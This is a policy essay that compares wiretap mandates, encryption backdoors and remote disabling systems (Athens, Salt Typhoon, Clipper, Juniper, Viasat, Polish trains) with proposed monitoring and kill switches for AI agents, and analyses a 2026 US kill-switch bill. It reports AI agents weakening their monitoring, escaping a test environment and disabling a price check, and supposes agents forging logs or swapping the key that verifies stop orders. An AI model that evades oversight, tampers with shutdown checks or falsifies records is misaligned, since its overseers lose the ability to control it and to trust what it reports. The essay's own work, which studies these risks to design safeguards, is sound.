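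As a safeguard, Section 105 of the American law CALEA, quoted in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), allows a tap on a carrier's switching premises only with legal authority and the "affirmative intervention" of an individual employee.

The customer must not notice a wiretap, because a suspect who knew about it would stop talking. Carriers also tell as few of their staff as possible, since any of them could warn the suspect. Most technicians maintain the switches without knowing which lines the police are tapping. This secrecy makes wiretapping useful, but it also leaves few people able to notice when someone misuses it.

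### Athens, 2004–05

Ericsson included the copying function in a software upgrade that Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, installed in its switches in early 2003. Vodafone had not bought the optional program for managing the function. The Greek decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only in March 2005.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of Vodafone's switches, and in October they installed it in a fourth. The software altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in a switch to use the switch's dormant wiretapping function directly. It sent copies of calls to "shadow" mobile phones, 14 of which the intruders had registered that summer.

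Prevelakis and Spinellis describe several ways the software hid itself. It left its own processes out of the list technicians could call up, and it probably falsified the checksums they used to detect altered code. An administrator who typed six spaces after a harmless command could switch off both the activity log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off. The intruders also kept the tapped numbers in an area of memory hidden from the rest of the switch. An audit might therefore have missed the taps even if Vodafone had owned the management program.

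On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and on 4 March Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised software. The intruders had tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

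Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. Its chief executive had the software removed on 8 March, before police could use it to locate the shadow phones. The switches kept their activity logs for only five days because billing data needed the space. In July, an upgrade wiped the access logs on two of the three servers used to manage the switches, and Vodafone later destroyed the visitors' books for the period. The Greek privacy regulator fined the company 76 million euros in December 2006.

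Nobody has established publicly who did it, whether someone inside Vodafone helped, or how many calls the intruders heard or recorded. Costas Tsalikidis, who ran network planning at Vodafone, died in an apparent suicide the day after the order to remove the software. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no proof that he was involved. According to headlines collected by the podcast Darknet Diaries, a Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent.

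Athens is the clearest of the three cases because investigators recovered the software and could see that it used the interception function. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend keeping such records on a separate computer with its own software to protect them. The same separation is the main argument for monitoring agents from a security processor.

### Insiders at Telecom Italia

Employees abused the network at Telecom Italia, Italy's largest telephone company. In September 2006, police arrested the company's former head of security, a private detective and several others. Milan prosecutors accused them of compiling secret files on politicians, business people and journalists over several years, partly from the company's call records. Estimates of the number of people affected range from about 4,000 to 6,000. The former head of security later accepted a plea bargain.

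The case began with the prosecutors' inquiries into the detective's business. Investigators also learned that staff could use Radar, a system meant to detect fraud, to look up who had called whom without leaving a trace.

It is uncertain how much wiretapping took place. Some accounts describe thousands of tapped phones, but there is much better evidence that call records were misused than that conversations were recorded. Italy passed an emergency decree that month to have illegally compiled files destroyed. The decree protected the victims but made it harder for anyone else to find out what had happened.

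The Telecom Italia case is therefore weaker evidence than the Athens case about the interception function itself. It does show a limit of safeguards like the one in section 105, which requires an employee to activate each tap. Such a rule can stop an outsider acting alone but gives little protection if the employee is part of the scheme.

### Salt Typhoon

In late September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had broken into American internet providers. Microsoft had named the group Salt Typhoon. In early October, the newspaper reported that the group had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

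Counts of the victims vary. The FCC says the campaign hit at least eight American communications companies and affected dozens of countries. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, gives at least nine. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) refers to hundreds of companies, presumably including many outside the United States or outside the telephone business.

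The hackers collected call records and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. Senator Mark Warner told the *Washington Post* in November 2024 that the hackers had listened to calls live, had moved between carriers through trusted connections between their networks, and were still in the networks. EFF thinks the damage would have been much worse if websites had not already encrypted more than 90 per cent of web traffic.

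In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of the story about the wiretap systems when they said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) goes further and reports that investigators concluded the hackers had breached systems used for lawful intercepts. Defense One (2025) reports that they breached some of the carriers' wiretap systems.

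It is much less clear that the hackers got in through these systems. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell said the systems "became an open door for Chinese intelligence". But the FCC, citing a joint advisory by security agencies, attributes the break-ins to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7, an old protocol carriers use to exchange information about calls, for some early reconnaissance but not to gain access.

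Some commentators have become more certain without citing new evidence. In *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) wrote that the hackers "might have accessed" the wiretap systems. Six months later, in *Arguing Against CALEA*, Schneier (2025) wrote that Salt Typhoon had used CALEA access to spy on Americans, and supported this with a summary of the same newspaper report.

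The hackers probably entered through poorly maintained equipment and reached the wiretap systems afterwards, but no public account describes their route in enough detail to confirm this. It is also unclear whether they intercepted the politicians' calls through the wiretap systems or by some other means.

### A rule that lasted ten months

On 16 January 2025, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception, according to a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee. It also proposed further cybersecurity rules. In a letter later that year, Wyden and Warner asked the administration to encourage the FCC to keep mandatory minimum standards.

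The FCC, under a new chairman, voted two to one on 20 November 2025 to rescind the ruling. It argued that its predecessors had misread a law about wiretaps in one part of the network as a power to regulate security throughout it. It also considered a single set of rules ineffective, and noted that carriers had agreed to fix vulnerable equipment faster, review who has access, look harder for intruders and share more information. The carriers' trade groups welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) because it left them free to respond quickly to new threats. Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that Salt Typhoon had shown how little incentive companies have to fix security flaws.

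The FCC's reading of section 105 is plausible, since the text covers who may activate a tap, not how a carrier maintains its routers. But the result is lopsided, because federal law requires carriers to keep the wiretap access function, while much of the security around it depends on voluntary commitments, supplemented by state laws and disclosure rules for public companies.

### The FBI's own system, 2026

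Intercepted information also needs protection after it leaves the carrier. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its systems, which stores data on calls to and from surveillance targets. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) identifies it as part of the Digital Collection System Network. The system was unclassified and did not hold the content of the calls.

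According to Nextgov/FCW, the breach exposed targets' phone numbers, and the intruders gained access through a third party. The Justice Department classified it as a "major incident" under federal security law. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also contained personal information about people under investigation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it.

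This breach happened at the other end of the process from the carriers' switches, so it is not evidence that the wiretap functions in those switches are unsafe. But a list of targets is valuable even without recordings. A foreign intelligence service that finds its spy's number on the list can warn the spy or bring them home. Anyone who collects alerts about AI agents from many companies would hold a similar list, showing which agents investigators had noticed and, by omission, which they had missed.

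### What wiretaps yield

The case for CALEA rests partly on the value of wiretaps in criminal investigations. The US courts' annual report on wiretaps in criminal cases lists 3,168 authorised wiretaps, 12,412 arrests and 1,248 convictions for 2016. Most of the wiretaps were for drug investigations. These are substantial results from few orders in a country of more than 300 million people.

However, it is hard to measure CALEA's value from these figures. In 2015, the courts counted 4,148 wiretaps and 4,448 arrests, or about 1.1 arrests per wiretap, and the next year the ratio rose to about 3.9. A few very large investigations can change the ratio greatly, and many convictions come years after the wiretap. The reports also leave out foreign-intelligence surveillance, which may matter more to the government than ordinary criminal cases.

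More fundamentally, the reports don't estimate how many of these people the police would have caught by other means. Police also used wiretaps before 1994, so CALEA made a difference only for wiretaps that would have failed or taken too long without a built-in function. That number is probably well above zero, given how much telephone technology has changed, but the annual reports don't include it.

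### Poor security or a bad mandate?

Defenders of the mandate can blame the carriers for Salt Typhoon, and the FCC's account of known flaws and avoidable weaknesses supports them. So does a June 2022 report commissioned by CISA, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, according to Gallagher. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards before the hack. According to Defense One, he also believes that carriers neglected standard precautions and federal agencies failed to hold them to account.

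T-Mobile had to comply with the same law as AT&T and Verizon, but SC Media reports that it largely avoided a widespread breach by spotting the intruders early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. A company could therefore comply with the law and still avoid a serious breach, though T-Mobile did not keep intruders out entirely.

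Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued the opposing case before a House committee on 2 April 2025. In testimony that Schneier quotes, he said CALEA's requirements had hardly changed in three decades, while the networks that had to implement them had changed radically. He argued that illegal eavesdroppers now had many more ways in, and that breaking into a telephone network had become much like any other computer intrusion. He concluded that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable".

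Most Americans will never be investigated, but the law exposes them to risk too by putting a wiretap interface in every switch that serves them. In a passage quoted by Muffett, Blaze called this "effectively an open invitation to foreign adversaries".

The two explanations are compatible. Poor security let the hackers in, and the mandate affected what they could find once inside. Without CALEA, they could still have stolen call records, because carriers keep these for billing. But it would have been harder for them to find a central list of the people under surveillance, or a ready-made tool for copying calls. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Blaze told lawmakers CALEA made the hack possible. That claim is too strong for the break-in as a whole, but reasonable for the wiretap information.

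Blaze's practical proposals were continual security testing, which would clearly help, and wiretap functions that are off by default. The Athens case gives some reason to doubt the second, because Vodafone's wiretap function was already dormant when the intruders arrived. If "off" is only a software setting, someone who controls the telephone switch can turn it on. Leaving the code out until a carrier receives a court order would be safer, though slower.

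Lear (2025), in *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore*, thinks critics give up on better designs too easily. Security experts often say that no access function can admit only the right people, and Lear replies that this is not a law of physics. The paper lists nine research proposals from 2014 to 2024, including tamper-resistant audits of intercept requests and a scheme that splits the power to disclose data among several agencies. Lear takes no position on their quality and notes that governments have adopted none of the approaches that improve on current practice. The proposals may well be safer than what carriers use today, but auditing requests would not have stopped the Athens intruders, who never submitted a request.

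### The missing denominator

The cases show that a uniform access function in shared infrastructure can be used against the people it was meant to protect. In Athens, the intruders targeted about 100 phones, but the same function could have tapped any customer whose calls passed through those switches. The secrecy that kept suspects from noticing lawful taps also helped hide the illegal ones, which lasted about seven months and were discovered through a software bug. A mandated tap that let officials secretly read AI agents' traffic at a provider or gateway would carry the same risks. Misuse of a stop function would be discovered sooner, because an owner usually notices when an agent stops working, but the damage might already be done.

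The cases cannot show how often this happens. Lear sets out the usual formula for expected loss, which multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its cost and adds up the results:

expected loss = P₁ × L₁ + P₂ × L₂ + … + Pₙ × Lₙ

Estimating the probability of a breach requires knowing how many systems were at risk and for how long. Suppose intruders have misused the wiretap functions of ten carriers in 20 years. If 100 carriers had such functions throughout, that is ten breaches in 2,000 carrier-years, or a chance of one in 200 per carrier each year. If 10,000 carriers had them, the chance is one in 20,000. Nobody has published a reliable count of the mandated systems that were never breached, and some that seem safe may have undetected intruders.

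A fair comparison would also need carriers without the wiretapping function, to separate the risk it adds from the risk that every telephone network faces. Lear points out that the expected loss from having an access mechanism must be weighed against the expected loss from not having it, including crimes the police then fail to stop. Much of that harm is hard to value in money.

Regulators could supply some of the missing data. FCC rules already require a carrier that discovers an illegal tap on its premises, or a compromised lawful one, to tell the affected law-enforcement agencies. Publishing yearly totals of those reports and the number of carriers with working intercept systems would give a minimum rate of such incidents without revealing any surveillance target.

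## What happened to encryption backdoors and remote off-switches

A wiretap gives officials access to calls that the carrier could already hear. An encryption backdoor goes further, because it opens messages that only the sender and recipient could otherwise read. A remote off-switch gives its holder control over someone else's machine.

Encryption backdoors and remote off-switches can fail in four ways. The design may have a flaw, someone may steal or replace the key, the key's rightful holder may misuse it, or a fault may trigger the function. People often cite one kind of failure as proof of another, and the Clipper chip is probably the best-known example.

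### What the Clipper flaw allowed

The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993. The chip encrypted calls and data with a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the government kept a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Matt Blaze, the later critic of CALEA, was then a researcher at AT&T. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes how officials were supposed to get in. Each conversation had its own session key, and the sending chip had to transmit a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" with three parts:

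- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip (80 bits)
- a checksum (16 bits)

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. An official who had tapped the line would use the family key to read the serial number, then take that number to the two federal agencies that each held half of the chip's unique key. With both halves, the official could recover the session key and decrypt the conversation.

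To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip decrypted nothing until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip didn't know the sender's unique key, so it couldn't tell whether the field contained the right session key. It could only test the checksum, and a random string of 128 bits had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze had a computer try random strings on a prototype card, at 38 milliseconds each:

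38 milliseconds × 65,536 ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

Forging the field took too long for a phone call but was acceptable for e-mail or stored files, and 60 cards working together would have needed less than 45 seconds. The receiver accepted the forged field, and the cipher still fully protected the message. An official who intercepted the message would have found a correct checksum next to a meaningless serial number and a useless key. Two users who both wanted to avoid the escrow didn't need a forgery, because the receiver's chip could generate a field and feed it back to itself.

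Blaze writes that the methods do not reveal encrypted traffic, and that in some sense they made users safer by removing the access field as a target. To listen in, an eavesdropper would have needed the escrowed keys, and there is no public record of anyone stealing them.

Later accounts often blur the difference between a backdoor that outsiders can exploit and the flaw Blaze found, which the chip's own user exploited in his experiments. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) mentions Blaze's "fundamental cryptographic flaw" directly after the argument that a backdoor is available to anyone who discovers it, without explaining that these are different problems. NVIDIA's warning about Clipper likewise refers to flaws that "malicious parties" could use.

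The government replied in June 1994 that Clipper had met its basic objective, which NIST (1994) described as giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. That claim was fair for users who followed the rules, but a criminal with some technical help had little reason to follow them.

Blaze thought that a checksum of 32 or 64 bits would have prevented the forgery, but that it would probably have required redesigning many of the products. He also considered a chip that protected the government's access by destroying itself after receiving too many invalid fields, but this would have given an off-switch to anyone able to add noise to the line.

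Clipper would probably have failed even without the flaw. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) points out that the growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target. Clipper also required special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no extra cost. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, a telephone attachment that sold for more than 1,000 dollars. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on escrow and relaxed the export rules it had used to promote it.

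In 2010, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it didn't prevent them from getting the evidence in any of them, despite earlier police warnings that it would stop them from monitoring communications. Blaze explains that investigators could usually find the readable text, or the keys, on a computer at one end of the conversation. Those figures predate messaging apps that encrypt everything by default, so they are weak evidence about police work today. But Blaze's explanation still applies to agents that run on hosted models, because the model providers hold the readable text.

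Clipper mainly shows how a backdoor can be evaded. The receiving chip checked that a record had the right form but could not check whether it was true. A monitor of AI agents could have the same weakness if it relied on log entries that the agent wrote itself.

### The constant that someone replaced at Juniper

The Juniper Networks case is much better evidence that outsiders can take over a backdoor. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. Encryption software makes its keys with such generators, which stretch a small secret number, called the state, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can predict the keys.

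Dual EC used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. In each round, the generator multiplied both points by its secret state, s. It output most of the x-coordinate of sQ and used the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points made sure that P = dQ and kept the number d. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and calculate:

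d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives them the generator's next state, and so every number that follows. The output omits two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so they have to try at most 65,536 possibilities. To anyone without d, the stream looks random. Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013, the *New York Times*, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to be vulnerable, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

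Juniper used the Dual EC random number generator in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and the US government relied on to encrypt traffic between offices. In 2013 it assured customers that they were safe because it had chosen its own points and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), which retells an investigation first published in 2016, reports that the second generator never ran in the normal configuration. The code for the two generators shared a counter. Dual EC's code set it to 32, but the second generator's code ran only while it was 31 or lower. The laboratory that certified the product had missed this error.

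The 2008 software release that introduced Dual EC also lengthened a random number that the firewall sent unencrypted at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of output to recover the generator's state, so anyone who knew the secret number d corresponding to Juniper's constant Q could then have decrypted much of the traffic they recorded. Juniper has not explained how it chose Q, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone had that d.

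In 2012, someone got into Juniper's source code, replaced Q with a point of their own, and changed the expected answer to a self-test. This replaced the old key with their own, so they didn't need to steal the old one. Juniper then distributed the altered software in official releases for more than three years, until a code review uncovered the change in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders had links to the Chinese government.

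To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q for which they knew d. They could then decrypt a connection using only its data packets. They also found that the intruders' version produced numbers indistinguishable from those of earlier versions, so no test of the output could have revealed the replacement. Adding secret access to a program that has none usually takes extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice than a replaced Q.

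Nobody has shown that Juniper's original Q was a deliberate backdoor, but the case shows that keeping the key secret is not enough. Suppose a law required every agent gateway to encrypt a copy of its traffic for investigators. An intruder who replaced the investigators' public key in the gateway's software with their own could read those copies, even if the investigators' private key stayed secret.

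### Viasat's modems

Remote control is a closer parallel to a kill switch. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems lost their connection to Viasat's KA-SAT network, which provided internet access across Europe. The company's account is *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

The attack had two parts. Shortly after 3 a.m. universal time, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine began to push other customers offline. While staff dealt with that, an intruder was also inside the network. The intruder had entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the system operators used to manage customers' modems. From there, they sent management commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Starting at about 4.15 a.m., large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes.

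Viasat describes the commands as "legitimate" and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems' software or the normal update process. The intruder had in effect gained the operator's control over the modems, which carried out the commands as designed.

The attack apparently targeted Ukraine, where it affected several thousand customers, but it affected many more elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity. US officials blamed the Russian military, according to a *Washington Post* report listed in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case page from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre.

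A factory reset could restore the modems, but the customers were scattered across a continent and Viasat dealt with them through distributors. Viasat repaired some modems over the air. For many others a replacement was quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

Viasat managed its modems from one place through a system that it hadn't intended as a kill switch. But a system that can change the settings of 30,000 machines can usually break them too. Companies that manage agents centrally should expect their systems to have the same power, whatever they call the function.

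One defence is to limit how many machines a command can affect. If Viasat's system had allowed changes to only 100 modems an hour, disabling 30,000 would have taken twelve and a half days, and staff would very probably have caught the intruder first. An emergency stop for agents can't be that slow, but it can be restricted to pausing them, so that an owner can resume the work soon after a false order. Commands that delete agents' files or change their instructions can be slower and more closely checked.

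### Trains that stopped in other companies' workshops

In the spring of 2022, an independent Polish workshop called SPS finished servicing a train for the Lower Silesian Railways, and the train wouldn't move. The on-board computer showed that everything was ready, but no power reached the motors. The same thing happened to the next train. SPS had won the work by bidding about $750,000 less than Newag, the trains' manufacturer.

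BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) recounts how SPS found its next contractor by searching the web for "Polish hackers". Members of the security group Dragon Sector and a colleague copied the software from the trains' computers and worked out what it did. In one version they found the map coordinates of several workshops and a rule that disabled a train after it spent at least ten days in one of them. One of the workshops was Newag's own, where the rule had an extra condition, presumably for testing. Other code disabled a train after someone replaced a certain component, and some made a train "break down" after a million kilometres. The team found undocumented functions in 24 of the 29 trains it examined.

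Sergiusz Bazański, a team member who posts online as q3k, adds that the locked trains displayed false error codes. Staff could unlock some of them by pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the cab, until newer software removed that option. The trains also had a unit that reported the state of the lock over the mobile network and in some cases appeared able to lock the train remotely. But most of the locks needed no remote command, because the train's software checked for conditions that someone had written into it in advance.

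If the researchers are right, Newag used its legitimate control of the trains' software to take work from competitors. Newag denies this. In a position paper, Newag (2025) blames anomalies in the trains' systems on unauthorised interference by the hackers and rejects responsibility for them. It has also sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement.

The evidence favours the researchers. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) reports that Poland's national computer emergency team considered their conclusions trustworthy. In its lawsuit, Newag also acknowledges that the researchers installed no modified software, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier suggestion that competitors had tampered with the trains. The first trains had stopped before SPS hired the researchers. According to *We've not been trained for this*, Calendify's summary of a talk by the researchers, operators later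 said they had paid Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, which took Newag ten minutes.

The locks also disabled some trains by mistake. According to PC Gamer's report of an earlier talk, one version disabled any train that had gone more than ten days without running at 60 kilometres an hour for at least three minutes. Because of these mistakes, a later version waited 21 days and also checked the train's location.

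Another train refused to run on 21 November 2022, when it was in normal service, and reported a compressor fault that mechanics could not find. Its software contained a rule to report the fault if three conditions were all true:

- the day is 21 or later
- the month is 11 or later
- the year is 2021 or later

The programmer presumably wanted the train to fail from 21 November 2021, when it was due for servicing. But the train went in early and returned to work in January 2022, when the rule no longer applied because the month number was 1. The rule first took effect in November 2022, and would do so again in the last days of every November and December. Woźniak explains that the researchers left this lock in place because removing it meant altering the program, and the railway would then have needed a new safety certificate.

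An agent's maker could do something similar without a visible kill switch. The harness in the purchasing example might time out or lose orders whenever the company connected it to a rival's model. The owner would see that the agent had stopped working but would probably blame the rival.

### Phones that thieves can't reactivate

Remote disabling has also done what its supporters promised. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 to make stolen iPhones worthless. When the owner turns on the phone's tracking feature, Apple's servers link the phone to the owner's account. If a thief erases the phone and tries to set it up again, the phone has to contact Apple's servers, which will not activate it without the owner's password.

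Officials in New York, San Francisco and London compared thefts before and after the change. In the first six months, iPhone robberies in San Francisco fell by 38 per cent, while robberies of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock at the time, rose by 12 per cent. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell by 24 per cent and those of Samsung devices rose by 3 per cent. After a year, the officials reported that iPhone thefts had fallen by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved.

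These officials had campaigned for the locks, so they had an interest in good results. Some thieves probably switched to other brands, which would mean total thefts fell by less than the iPhone figures suggest. But the contrast between brands is hard to explain without the lock, because a general fall in street crime should have affected thefts of both.

The benefit hasn't lasted everywhere. London police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, up from about 64,000 the year before. Locks reduce what thieves can earn from a phone, but organised gangs still ship many stolen phones abroad, where dealers can break them up for parts or try to trick the owners into revealing their passwords.

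Attackers have also abused the lock with stolen passwords. In May 2014, they used the tracking feature to lock iPhones, mostly in Australia, and demand a ransom from the owners. The damage was much smaller than at Viasat, partly because each password gave control of only one person's devices.

The phone lock is a good model for agents partly because of that narrow reach. An owner who can cut off their own agent's credentials has much the same power, and a thief who steals that power can use it only on that owner's agents. The phone lock is also a good model because the person who gives the order is usually the one harmed by a mistake. California wrote the owner's control into law for phones sold from July 2015. The lock had to be on by default, but the owner could turn it off, and any government request to use it to cut off service was subject to the state's rules on court orders.

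NVIDIA relies on the same distinction when it accepts phone locks but rejects kill switches in chips. The distinction is incomplete, though, because Apple's servers ultimately control whether a phone can be activated. Apple could technically refuse to activate anyone's phone, including one that wasn't stolen.

### Reading agents' activity and stopping agents

All four kinds of failure can affect a system that reads agents' activity and one that stops agents, but with different results.

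| Failure | In a system that reads agents' activity | In a system that stops agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the design | An agent sends false records, or an outsider reads true ones | An agent avoids the stop, or an outsider triggers it |
| Stolen or replaced key | An intruder reads everything that the key opens | An intruder halts many agents at once, or makes genuine stop orders fail |
| Misuse by the rightful holder | The holder reads private messages or a competitor's plans | The holder disables agents to win business or punish an opponent |
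| Accidental trigger | The system copies the wrong person's data | Agents stop during legitimate work |

The greatest danger in a system that reads data is that someone else secretly takes over its key. The victim's equipment keeps working, so nothing seems wrong. Juniper's customers used the altered firewalls for more than three years, and the illegal wiretaps in Athens lasted about seven months. At Viasat, by contrast, staff saw modems going offline during the attack. Accidental triggers matter most in systems that shut equipment down, because a monitor that copies a few extra records rarely interrupts anyone's work.

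People notice an unauthorised shutdown quickly, but they may not know why it happened. The Polish railway knew at once that its trains had stopped, but finding the cause took months of analysis because the software reported faults that didn't exist. A stop function for agents should therefore send the owner a signed message stating who ordered the shutdown and why, so that the owner can tell it from a crash.

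An intruder may also hold a stolen stop key unnoticed for months and wait for the worst moment to use it. The attack on Viasat came on the first morning of a war. A replaced key could be even harder to spot. An agent with access to the software that verifies stop orders could swap the verification key, as the Juniper intruders swapped Q, and the agent's owner would find out only when a genuine order failed. Regular drills on a few agents would expose such tampering. Drills would not have helped Juniper's customers, because the intruders' access didn't interfere with anything the customers could test.

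Harm from a shutdown can also be repaired more fully than harm from stolen secrets. Viasat could send out new modems, and the researchers got most of the trains running again, though neither could restore the service people had lost in the meantime. Once an intruder has copied a secret, nobody can undo the copying. Deleting old records limits how much an intruder can take at once, but a stop function doesn't need to store past messages at all.

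## Who should be able to give the stop order

Owners can stop their own agents, and model providers can suspend their customers. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed letting the government order a stop as well. Under their AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), the Department of Homeland Security could give the order through the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the company that provides the model would operate the switch.

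### Which companies need a switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a print dated ten days before the bill's introduction, covers AI systems whose development took more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it meets three conditions:

- it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface
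- it and its affiliates earned at least 500 million dollars from the technology in the previous calendar year

The bill could therefore cover a large seller of agents built on somebody else's model, and a hosting firm that earned enough from an open-weight model. It would not cover someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Rep. Ted Lieu argues for acting anyway, saying in an interview reported by his office that closed models are already hacking other companies.

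The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It could therefore extend the law to smaller companies without a new vote in Congress, much as the FCC extended the wiretap mandate to broadband.

Within the same 90 days, the department would have to require covered companies to be able to stop running the model, end users' access, and shut the system down. Companies would also need to be able to suspend an account, user or pattern of use that either the company or the department considers risky. The department would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital, for example, could keep using a scheduling agent that works well enough on last year's model. But the department would only have to consider these milder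 steps, so the final rule might leave them out.

### What would justify an order

The department could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least 100 million dollars in damage.
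- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. The bill lists a system that alters safety restrictions without permission as an example of lost control. The purchasing agent would qualify if it disabled the harness's price check, even with only 5,000 euros at stake. OpenAI's two October cases would probably qualify too, because the agents weakened their monitoring during ordinary work. The government's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a model with millions of users over a paper order. But the department would decide what is proportionate, and a court could review that decision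 only afterwards.

All four kinds exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during such a test and involved an unreleased model. It is uncertain whether the exclusion would apply to that break-in. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it covers only companies that offer the technology to others.

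The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies would otherwise have to report every escape they staged, and some might test less. A better rule would still exclude whatever stays inside the test but require companies to report any effect on outsiders.

### An order that applies during the appeal

A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department then verifies this, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress.

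The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order remains in force while it waits. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. For example, if an order takes a model offline at noon on a Monday and the company files its request at noon on Wednesday, the department can refuse it by not answering by noon the following Monday, when the model will have been offline for a week.

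The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and nothing in the bill seems to prevent it from asking on the first day. The bill does not specify whether the court can suspend the order while it considers the case, although federal appeals courts generally can.

Two omissions in the bill matter more than the deadlines. It sets no expiry date for the order, so the order could stay in force long after the danger had passed. It also lets the company appeal but not its customers, who may lose more from the shutdown.

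Few companies would defy an order and wait for the court. The penalty for defying one could reach 20 million dollars a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days.

The secrecy clause is much narrower than the secrecy around wiretaps. It exempts companies' non-public submissions from federal, state and local public-records laws. Users would still learn of an order, so misuse would be easier to notice than it was in Athens. But outsiders might be unable to obtain the incident report behind the order, and they would need it to judge whether the department was right.

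On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. If that fails, somebody will have to reintroduce it, but its chances may improve because House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November.

### The shutdown that needed no kill-switch law

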